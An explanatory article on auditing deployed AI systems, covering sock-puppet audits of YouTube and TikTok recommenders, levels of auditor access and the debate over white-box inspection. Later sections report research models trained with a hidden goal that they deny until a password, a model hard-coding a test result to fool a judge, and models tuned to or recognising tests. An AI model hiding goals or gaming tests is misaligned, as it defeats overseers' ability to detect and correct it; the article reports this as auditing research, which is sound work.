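# External behavioural audits and internal inspection of deployed AI systems

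## Two ways to audit a deployed system, and what each lets the auditor see

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, often by people who had no part in building it, to find out whether it causes harm or works as its owner claims. This section covers systems already in public use, such as the software that picks the next video on a platform or a chatbot that answers questions for millions of people. An outsider can examine them in two ways. A behavioural audit gives the system inputs and studies only its outputs. An internal inspection examines the system's code, its weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal representations (the numbers in which it encodes an input, a user or an item while it computes).

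External audits and internal inspection both predate modern AI. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names and compare the replies. The precedent for inspection comes from air travel. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that many travel agents used, and set it to list American's own flights first. In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required the operators of all such systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria they used to rank flights and the weight of each. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues drew on both histories when they proposed that researchers audit internet platforms.

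### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. It has to choose quickly from a very large pool, so it works in stages. The first stage, candidate generation, uses fast, rough methods to narrow the pool to a shortlist. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a general account from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a shortlist of a few hundred items. On X, the shortlist is about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), one of the few audits based on a platform's own code.

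For each candidate, the system then estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The estimate is based on how similar users engaged with similar items, not on a programmed theory of the person. A common way to compute similarity is to embed users and items as points in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. Training places users near the items they tend to engage with. The dimensions are unlabelled and can encode traits that the company never recorded. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the company seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, and Netflix answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Both could be right, because viewing history contains enough information to infer something close to race.

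Ranking comes next. In the simplest case the system adds up the predictions, each multiplied by a weight that the company has chosen:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ might be the predicted probability of a like and p₂ that of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, a video with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.2. A video with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.35 and ranks higher. If the weight on comments is cut to 1, the order flips, although no user has changed. Platforms differ in what they reward, and YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time.

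Filters remove items that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that moderation systems have flagged as unsafe. X runs filters both before and after ranking. The last step adds advertisements and, on many platforms, varies the posters and topics in the feed.

Recommenders are poor at predicting whether a user will engage with any single post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok, with only a little over 5 per cent. Recommenders are accurate in the aggregate, so an auditor learns very little from a handful of recommendations.

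### How a language model works

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine a token's list with information from earlier tokens and transform the result. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with every input.

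At the end of the stack, the activations for the latest token yield a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Many models write out their reasoning in the same way before they answer.

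Auditors with full access can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight, an activation or part of the input changed very slightly. They can use gradients to search for an input that triggers bad behaviour instead of guessing. A person typing into the chatbot tests the model together with the standing instructions and the input and output filters that the company usually puts around it.

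The two kinds of system are becoming more alike. The notes to xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) describe a feed that ranks posts with a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Most language models are also transformers.

### The kinds of platform audit

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing a platform. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) used a very similar list to sort 62 published audits. Eight of them dealt with recommendation, far fewer than dealt with search engines.

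In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and analyse it. This is difficult because companies guard their code, and reading code may not reveal what it will do. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, until some resorted to running data through it and watching the result. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that discrimination can lie in the combination of an algorithm and its data, even when no single line of code is discriminatory. In the case of the Netflix thumbnails, for example, a search of the code for a variable called "race" would have found nothing.

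A scraping audit uses a script that sends a platform many queries and stores the answers. In a case that Bandy describes, Latanya Sweeney analysed 2,184 Google searches for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. A script with no viewing history can't show how the platform treats different users differently. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a review of 176 platform audits, therefore classifies scraping studies by whether the researchers modelled a particular kind of user, rather than by the tool they used.

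Sock-puppet accounts supply that missing user. They are test accounts, usually automated, that act like users so that researchers can record the platform's response. Researchers can make two accounts identical except for one trait, as with the CVs. One such audit of Google's advertising gave its accounts browsing profiles that implied different races. The "white" accounts saw more housing advertisements, and the "Black" accounts saw more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. The method's weakness is that the accounts may not behave like real users. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) warn in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* that without a benchmark against real users, researchers cannot tell whether such effects extend beyond the artificial accounts. Bandy lists a variant, the carrier puppet, whose activity reaches real people. Researchers who placed advertisements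 for science and engineering careers on Facebook, with no targeting by gender, found that the advertisements reached fewer women than men.

Other designs rely on real people. Researchers can pay or recruit them to carry out set tasks, or ask them to donate a record of what the platform showed them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites DataSkop, a project that collected YouTube recommendations from volunteers around the 2021 German election. Donated data come from real accounts with real histories, but researchers lose control over the conditions, tend to get an unrepresentative sample (as DataSkop did) and must handle a lot of personal information.

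### Levels of access

These designs were developed for platforms. For AI systems in general, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. The table follows this scheme, with examples for a video feed and a chatbot.

| Access | What the auditor has | Video feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Open a test account, watch videos, record the recommendations | Send prompts, read the replies |
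| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well | The predicted watch time behind each recommendation | The probability of each token, or the reasoning text |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The point at which the model places a test account among users and videos | Activations recorded during a reply, or further training to bring out a hidden ability |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, logs and staff | The filter rules, the history of changes to ranking weights, talks with engineers | Training data, results of internal tests, talks with the safety team |

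The first three rows give the auditor increasing levels of access to the model. The fourth, access to documents, is separate, because an auditor could have every document and still be unable to run a single query. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", which addresses a company's fear of theft by letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights.

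Sources classify some kinds of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat reasoning text as compatible with black-box access. One could argue that it is grey-box because it contains intermediate steps that the final answer may leave out.

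An auditor's access tends to depend on their position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches internal teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box access, and regulators with either. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically have only black-box access.

### What an auditor may want to know

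Suppose a video platform shows new accounts mostly videos from political party A. An auditor can ask what the system does, why, and what it would do in untested conditions.

Black-box access is enough to find out what the recommender does. The auditor opens many accounts, records the first few hundred recommendations on each and calculates party A's share. Reading the code could not replace this test, because the feed also depends on what people are uploading and watching that week.

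An auditor who asks why a feed tilts toward party A may want to know which input makes the difference, and test accounts can often settle that. If the auditor assigns new accounts at random to two cities, keeps everything else equal and finds the tilt in only one city, then location affects the feed. The auditor may instead want to know which part of the system produces the tilt, but several explanations fit the same feed. Party A may post more, the ranking model may predict longer watch times for its videos, a filter may be removing party B's videos, or an engineer may have changed a weight.

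With grey-box access, the auditor can narrow down the possible causes. If party B's videos have high predicted scores but still do not appear, a filter becomes a more likely cause. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model places a new account close to party A's supporters, look for a hand-set weight in the code and change logs, and ask staff what it was for. Bekavac and Mayer write that outside methods can show *that* a system behaves in a particular way but not *why*. They are right that these methods cannot show which component is responsible, but the methods can show which inputs affect the behaviour.

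An auditor working from outside can test whether the tilt persists on election day, in another country, or once the user starts following party B, but cannot test every condition. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for queries alone to give a complete understanding. Knowing the mechanism helps the auditor predict what will happen in untested conditions. A tilt caused by a filter on party B should last whatever the user watches, whereas one caused by a new account's starting position should fade as the account builds up a history. The auditor still needs more test accounts to check these predictions. Chatbots are harder to test because a harmful behaviour may appear only after a phrase that no tester thinks to type. Gradients and further training give the auditor ways to look for such behaviour without having to guess the phrase.

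Researchers disagree about how much access an audit should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* provides the basis for testing from outside, arguing that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs and that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue for looking inside the model, because some failures are hard to find through queries and the stronger tools need weights, activations and gradients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its records and staff. The fullest version of this approach is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of employees.

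## The case for auditing from outside: what test accounts found on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers who run sock-puppet audits see them as more than a substitute for access to the code, partly because they can start without the company's permission. In early 2024, the US Congress was debating whether to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. A group at New York University Abu Dhabi noticed that almost nobody had tested whether the app's main feed treated the two main US parties alike. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes how the group set up 21 phones and began collecting data in late April, in time for the presidential election. Inspecting the code would have first required ByteDance's agreement or a legal order.

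Outside auditors can also choose which questions to study and which remedies to test without the platform's approval. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube draws their children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian. The team ran accounts that imitated Kyrgyz children, and research assistants in Bishkek labelled the languages in the 10,741 videos YouTube returned. YouTube mostly recommended videos in languages other than Kyrgyz. An account that had just watched a run of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a brand-new one. The team could not see why, but it tested what families could do about it and found that sharing a device between generations reduced the share of Russian videos.

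Another argument is that only a test of the running system measures what people are shown. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) argues that recommender systems change too much to be certified once, from documents or managers' assurances. A test account, or sock puppet, records whatever the whole system delivers. It also follows a script, which keeps the user's behaviour fixed. Data from real users mix the platform's choices with the users' own, and *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is generally unclear how much of a problem on YouTube comes from each.

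Other people can, in principle, repeat such a test. The Abu Dhabi group posted its data online, and *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate audit during the same election, in which about 200 accounts viewed more than 217,000 different videos. Repetition is harder in practice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that re-running earlier audits three years later took roughly nine person-months and gave markedly different results.

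Many legal rules for platforms also concern what reaches the user. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, bars platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. A regulator can check what advertisements a 16-year-old gets by opening an account as one. The act also gives researchers some legal protection. TikTok's terms of service restrict automated accounts, but Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, read the act's Article 40(12) as permitting them for research on systemic risks. In the US, University of California lawyers reviewed the YouTube audit described in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023),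 and pointed to precedent that such research breaks neither the federal computer-fraud statute nor YouTube's terms.

### Which way political recommendations lean

Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sock-puppet accounts, which ran in automated browsers without signing in to Google. (YouTube also personalises through cookies.) Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories between very left and very right. To place a video on that scale, the team found Twitter users who had shared it and counted the prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures whom those users followed:

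slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video with counts of 10 on the left and 30 on the right scores 0.5, which puts it in the "right" category. Scores of 0.6 and above count as "very right".

After this training, the audit recorded each account's YouTube homepage. The first recommendation had a 58 per cent chance of being very left for very-left accounts, and a 65.5 per cent chance of being very right for very-right accounts. Across the eight videos a visitor typically sees without scrolling, these figures fell to 33.6 and 48 per cent. Among first recommendations, 16.2 per cent of those to very-left accounts were right or very right, while 8.3 per cent of those to very-right accounts were left or very left.

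The accounts in the middle give better evidence of YouTube's own lean. Those trained on centrist videos got more right-leaning first recommendations (44.4 per cent) than centrist ones (30.1 per cent). The team also trained just over 30 accounts on a balanced mix, with 40 per cent of the videos from each extreme and the rest from the centre, and these accounts' homepages leaned heavily right. Haroon and colleagues take all this to suggest a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm.

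The groups differed only in what they had watched, so the comparison shows that political viewing by itself changes the politics of the homepage. It does not show what causes the extra pull to the right. The cause could be the supply of right-wing videos or how long people watch them, rather than any rule about politics.

*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), from the Abu Dhabi group, reported the opposite lean. The team created 360 new Google accounts, each with its own phone number, and ran them on 36 phones between mid-December 2022 and early January 2023. Before the accounts had watched anything, only 3 per cent of their recommendations were news and politics. Of those videos, the team classed 51 per cent as Center, 42 per cent as Left and 6 per cent as Right. This mix was further to the left than the team's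 library of 11.5 million labelled videos.

Each account then watched 30 videos from one political class, followed by 30 from another. The team counted how many videos of the new class an account had to watch before that class outnumbered the old one in its recommendations and stayed ahead. Recommendations for accounts trained on Far Right videos switched to Far Left after 2 videos on average, while the reverse took 29. Switching from Right to Left took one video, but recommendations for accounts trained on Left videos had not switched to Right after all 30. The team repeated the test on the two extremes six months later and found the same asymmetry.

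It also tested whether the apparent political lean could come from YouTube's efforts to demote false content, if right-wing videos contained more misinformation. The group compared titles and transcripts with headlines that fact-checkers had rated false and found a match for only about 0.05 per cent of videos, with little difference between the classes. That makes the explanation less likely, although the method would miss false claims that no fact-checker had put in a headline. Some of the pull to the left could also be a pull towards popular comedy, because the labels put talk shows in the Left class.

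One audit found that YouTube leaned right and the other that it leaned left, but the two teams used different accounts and political labels and collected their data at different times. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (March 2022), an earlier version of the 100,000-account study, already reports the same 9,930,110 training videos, so that study's data are at least nine months older than the other team's. Neither result therefore refutes the other or supports a general claim that YouTube leans left or right.

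TikTok offers a cleaner setting for an audit because its "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another, leaving the user few choices. The Abu Dhabi group audited the feed for 27 weeks, from 30 April to 11 November 2024, and published the results in *Nature* as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Every week the group created 21 new accounts and placed them virtually in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and three did the same with Republican channels. In Georgia, three more accounts skipped this step. All the accounts then watched the feed for six days, giving each video up to ten seconds.

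Twenty-one accounts a week for 27 weeks makes 567 runs, one per account, and the group kept 323 of them. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the Texas phones lost their internet connection for part of the summer. The analysis paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, cut both to the same number of videos, and dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150. (The plan that the group registered in advance had set this minimum at 500, but the accounts got through fewer videos than expected.)

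The figures to use are those in the *Nature* version, in which 323 accounts received 284,093 recommendations. Other totals in circulation come from the preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025). Its introduction gives 381 runs and more than 340,000 videos, while its abstract and methods give 323 runs, as *Nature* does. The preprint does not explain the 381. The same passage of the introduction also has a slightly different value for one of the main results, so these numbers are probably left over from an earlier version of the data. The abstract's total of about 394,000 videos also includes those the accounts watched as training.

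Three language models classified the political videos from their English transcripts, which were available for just under a quarter of the distinct videos recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content favouring the other side. Most of the gap in opposing content came from attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9 per cent for Democratic accounts and 2.3 per cent for Republican ones. With attacks and praise combined, Democratic accounts saw about twice as much opposing material, at 17.1 per cent against 8.1 per cent, so the 7.5 per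 cent must be a gap in percentage points.

To test whether popularity explained the skew, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated several dozen variants of a feed that chose videos in proportion to their likes, plays, comments or the channel's followers. If popularity were the cause, the simulated feeds should have leaned Republican by a similar amount. All of them fell well short of that, and many leaned Democratic. The team estimated that the largest Republican advantage in engagement it could measure would have to be 9.4 times as large to account for the result.

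Two explanations remain possible after these tests. First, people may have watched Republican videos for longer, which the team could not check because TikTok does not publish watch time for each video. Second, TikTok may have responded partly to the type of creator. Of the 12 Democratic training channels, 8 belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. Yasir Zaki, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that it documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent" (*TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, 2026).

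A later audit of the same feed did not find a Republican skew. In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues ran eight US accounts with an interest in politics, four supporting the right and four opposing it, and TikTok served both groups their own side's videos at about the same rate. In January 2026 they ran four more accounts that watched and liked political videos from both sides equally. They scored the feed from −1, when every political video opposes the right, to +1, when every one supports it. The score for these four accounts started at about −0.7 and drifted to −0.8, so by the end roughly nine in ten political videos came from the left. Pecher and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings and suggest that events in the US at the time may have filled the platform with such videos. The 2024 Republican skew is much better documented than this result, which rests on only four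 accounts, but it was measured during an election campaign and may no longer hold.

### How quickly a feed narrows, and where it leads

Auditors have reached firmer conclusions about the speed of personalisation. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2026) measures how long TikTok takes to pick up an interest. Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 automated accounts in the summer of 2024, each interested in gaming, food or both. A language model checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the account's interest. If they did, the account liked the video, replayed it and followed its creator. Otherwise it moved on after playing 5 to 10 per cent of the video.

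The team then used a statistical test to find when matching videos began to appear more often. This happened after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, which the team estimated to be about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the full run of about a week, matching videos made up 67 per cent of the feed for gaming accounts, 52 per cent for food accounts and 67 per cent for accounts with both interests. For comparison, food videos made up 2 to 4 per cent of the feed for several gaming accounts.

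Even in the strongest cases, about a third of the videos lay outside the account's interest, and TikTok seems to have mixed them in steadily. A gaming account got a gaming video 68 per cent of the time after another gaming video and 67 per cent of the time after anything else, so the previous video hardly mattered. Accounts that were shown more videos matching their interest also saw fewer different hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Baumann and colleagues treat this as a loss of diversity, though some of it is almost inevitable, because gaming videos tend to share gaming hashtags.

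The experiment shows that TikTok reacts to these signals and how soon, but not why it responded faster to gaming than to food. The paper suggests that gaming videos may hold attention better, be more plentiful or be easier for TikTok to recognise, and data collected from outside TikTok are consistent with all three explanations. The experiment also lacks a neutral comparison because TikTok removed the accounts that had no interests. An account that likes, replays and follows without fail sends a stronger signal than most people do, so the measured speeds are probably closer to an upper limit than to an average.

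TikTok does not amplify every interest in this way. Pecher and colleagues compared the contested topics of US politics, vaccination, climate change and the belief that the earth is flat. In the part of the audit that isolates these topics, eight accounts per topic searched for and watched 25 videos about it, then spent up to an hour a day on the feed for 15 days, liking and bookmarking videos that matched their topic and view. They did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral alternative.

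The accounts received far more videos on some topics than on others. The politics accounts received 5,117 political videos in total, and politics soon settled at around 60 to 80 per cent of their feeds. The flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. In these last three groups, cooking videos gradually took over the feeds. Another 32 accounts watched videos on both cooking and a contested topic at the start. Cooking dominated their feeds almost at once, and a second round of 25 videos on the contested topic made little difference.

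Some topics may have faded from the test accounts' TikTok feeds because of a deliberate rule about sensitive topics, such as those that attract misinformation, or because the ranking model predicted little watch time for such videos. Both would look the same from a test account. Popularity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and for US politics had similar numbers of uses. A simple filter against false claims does not fit either, because accounts that wanted to see flat-earth beliefs debunked received almost nothing on the subject, while accounts that favoured the belief received far more.

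Critics have long worried about a different kind of drift, in which YouTube's recommendations lead from moderate videos to extreme ones. Haroon and colleagues tested this by starting their accounts on one of the training videos and following the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Within the very-left category, the average slant of the videos that very-left accounts saw moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Within the very-right category, the average for very-right accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79. These shifts are tiny, though statistically significant because there were so many accounts. However, the share of very-right videos rose by 37 per cent along the trail for very-right accounts, with no such rise on the left.

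The team also looked for channels that earlier researchers had classed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and peaked at 2.5 per cent at the tenth. Yet 36 per cent of test accounts were shown at least one such recommendation, because a small chance at every step adds up over a long trail. Quoting only the share of recommendations or only the share of accounts can make YouTube look harmless or dangerous. The list of channels is also broad, with categories for "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian".

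Neither of the two YouTube audits found that recommendations generally led towards extreme videos, although the two teams disagree about which side YouTube favours. In the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, the 360 accounts watched the top recommendation 30 times in a row. They tended to end up in the political centre, and the fewest stayed at the two extremes.

### Checking a legal duty: advertising to minors

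The audit by Solarova and colleagues comes closest to what a regulator would do. Article 28(2) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The act defines an advertisement as something the platform itself is paid to promote. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise its lipstick but nobody pays TikTok, the video does not count as an advertisement.

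To see what difference the definition makes, the team ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. In each pair, one account belonged to a fictitious minor and the other to an adult with the same interest, gender and location. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos in total. Software sorted these into formal advertisements bought through TikTok, commercial videos that the creator had labelled as such, commercial videos without the required label, and videos with no commercial purpose. It identified advertising of some kind in 1,346 videos. The team then checked how closely each advertisement's subject matched the account's interest, and treated a close match as evidence of profiling.

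TikTok showed minors fewer formal advertisements than adults, and the ones they saw had no detectable connection with their interests, which is consistent with compliance. Minors also saw less commercial content overall, but the other promotions they saw, both labelled and unlabelled, closely matched their interests. This effect was five to eight times as strong as the one the team measured for formal advertisements to adults, and it was strongest for unlabelled promotions.

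This result is a good argument for testing from outside. An inspector who reviewed TikTok's advertising system against Article 28(2) could well have found it in order and stopped there, since the law does not direct anyone to look at influencers. The test accounts recorded everything a teenager would see, whatever its legal category. Solarova and colleagues therefore want EU law to define advertising more broadly and extend the ban on profiling to match.

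They could make that proposal without knowing the mechanism, which their data do not reveal. TikTok's recommender system may not distinguish sponsored make-up videos from other make-up videos. If so, ordinary personalisation would produce the pattern without anyone at the company aiming advertisements at children. Or the system may detect promotions and still rank them by interest. A regulator choosing a remedy would want to know which, because TikTok would have to start detecting unlabelled promotions in the first case but could change how it ranks them in the second. The finding in TikTok's favour also needs some caution, because the three minor accounts received so few formal advertisements that the audit could have missed weak profiling.

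## The case for looking inside the model, and the reply to it

The audit of advertising to minors could not show why TikTok matched promotions to teenagers' interests. Casper and colleagues see such gaps as a reason to give auditors more access. When they wrote in early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading language models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and perhaps a model card (a developer's short summary of how it built and tested a model). Casper and colleagues feared that such limited access would become the permanent standard, and that weak audits would lead people to trust the systems more than they should.

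Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing company ORCAA, read their paper hoping to learn what more she could do with deeper access, and was disappointed. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she answers the five limitations they find in black-box audits. She accepts three as facts but denies that they matter to an auditor.

### Five limitations and O'Neil's replies

Casper and colleagues first argue that queries cannot cover every possible input, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). If a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it occurs on one input in 100,000, then 10,000 random queries will miss it about 90 per cent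 of the time. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's gradients to guide the search for inputs that cause failures.

O'Neil replies that she does not guess. She gathers all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. This largely answers the objection for software that scores patients or job applicants, because the inputs that matter most are those that real people submit. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* supports her preference for real records. It found that synthetic datasets tend to hide disparities, though it also warns that incomplete records can lead auditors to underestimate disparities. But a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no trace in the records, and a system awaiting release has no records to examine. O'Neil's method also requires more than black-box access,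 because the company has to hand over its data, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that some properties of a model may never show in its outputs. FAR.AI researchers trained a model to slip the word "incidentally" into answers about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it under aggressive questioning, until the questioner typed a password. This shows that asking a model about itself is a poor test, but it doesn't establish FAR.AI's broader claim, because the outputs did contain evidence of the goal. An auditor could have found it by comparing word counts in answers about physics and history, though few auditors would have thought to count "incidentally".

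Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying a system's components separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this limit a flaw. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix the problem should find out where it is. If an algorithm from the health company Optum treats Black patients badly, the auditor only needs to show that it does.

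The question then becomes what an auditor is for. O'Neil's definition works well when harm is already visible in outcomes, but less well when a single filter keeps the public from using a model's dangerous ability, because the audit must then assess harm that has not yet happened. Even so, auditors do not always need white-box access to examine a system's components separately. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access querying a model with its filters switched off, or querying a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

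Black-box results can also mislead. They depend on which queries the auditor chooses, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. O'Neil answers that auditors need not care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests. That is a fair reply about a bias that never affects an outcome. But consistency is hard to establish without repeated testing or some knowledge of what produces the results, and the reply does not address a developer that tunes a model to the tests, or a model that recognises them. O'Neil does not treat a passed test as a guarantee, and on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss how an audit can create a false sense of security.

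Auditors who test language models often use a second model to judge the replies, which adds another source of error. FAR.AI trained a model to answer a programming task by hard-coding the expected result for the one test case and confidently justifying the code. A small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, approved the answer even though its instructions warned against this trick. Stronger judges might not make this mistake, but the example illustrates FAR.AI's argument that white-box methods reduce the need for a trustworthy judge as capable as the model under test.

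Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box methods, which explain a decision by changing the input and observing the output, often fail to identify which feature caused the decision. Language models' own explanations tend not to match how they reached their decisions. O'Neil again agrees, calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and advises auditors to test for harm instead. But testing for harm does not explain a decision, and people in the EU who are harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, which somebody then has to check. With white-box access, auditors can also use gradients to measure how strongly each part of an input influenced the output. O'Neil's doubts could apply to these methods too, and Casper and colleagues admit that tools for interpreting models remain imperfect.

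Finally, they complain that black-box audits give developers little help in fixing the problems found. The main remedy is to train the system on the examples it failed, which can leave the cause in place. O'Neil accepts this too, but says that an auditor who is paid for repairs has a conflict of interest, because they gain from finding problems, or from finding only fixable ones. This is a good reason not to give one firm both jobs, but a weaker reason to deny an auditor the means of diagnosis, since the auditor could report which component failed and leave the repair to others.

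Auditors need more than the model to answer some questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that much of US law considers intent, which an auditor cannot learn from a trained model alone. Learning it requires outside-the-box access to documents and staff. Casper and colleagues add that access to training data lets auditors trace problems to their source. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

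The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of system in mind. O'Neil describes audits of decisions about people, while Casper and colleagues write largely about advanced general-purpose models. A common measure of discrimination is the gap between a system's average outputs for two groups, which auditors can estimate from the outputs alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating such gaps, while access mattered more for detecting lies.

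Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) give a different reply in *Fade to grey*. They accept that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones, but note that outside auditors usually have no choice but to work with black-box access. An auditor can also use the same black-box test on any system that takes the same inputs, whereas a white-box method may have to be rebuilt whenever the platform changes. The more an auditor relies on what a company discloses about its system, the more the result depends on the company's honesty. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore want auditors to assume as little as possible about how a system works inside, and want legal powers to verify whatever companies disclose.

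### How the internal tools work

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They argue that inspectors can find harmful capabilities inside a model regardless of how a company deploys it. That claim is too strong for methods that study activations, because activations depend on the input. Studying the weights alone would avoid that problem, but researchers have fully worked out only how networks perform simple tasks. An auditor who looks inside a model therefore still has to choose what to test it on.

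A **probe** is a small classifier that an auditor trains to read a property from the model's activations. To build a lie detector, Goyal and colleagues took replies labelled as honest or as lies in a published dataset. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers ran the replies back through the model, recorded the activations and averaged them over each reply. They trained the probe on some of the statements and tested it on others.

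Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, but the simplest kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned offset. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two honest replies produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 3), while two lies produce (4, 2) and (5, 3). Training might produce w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5. Both honest replies then score −1.5 and both lies score 1.5. A new reply with activations (4, 3) scores 0.5, so the probe classes it as a lie, though its score is closer to the boundary at zero than those of the other two lies.

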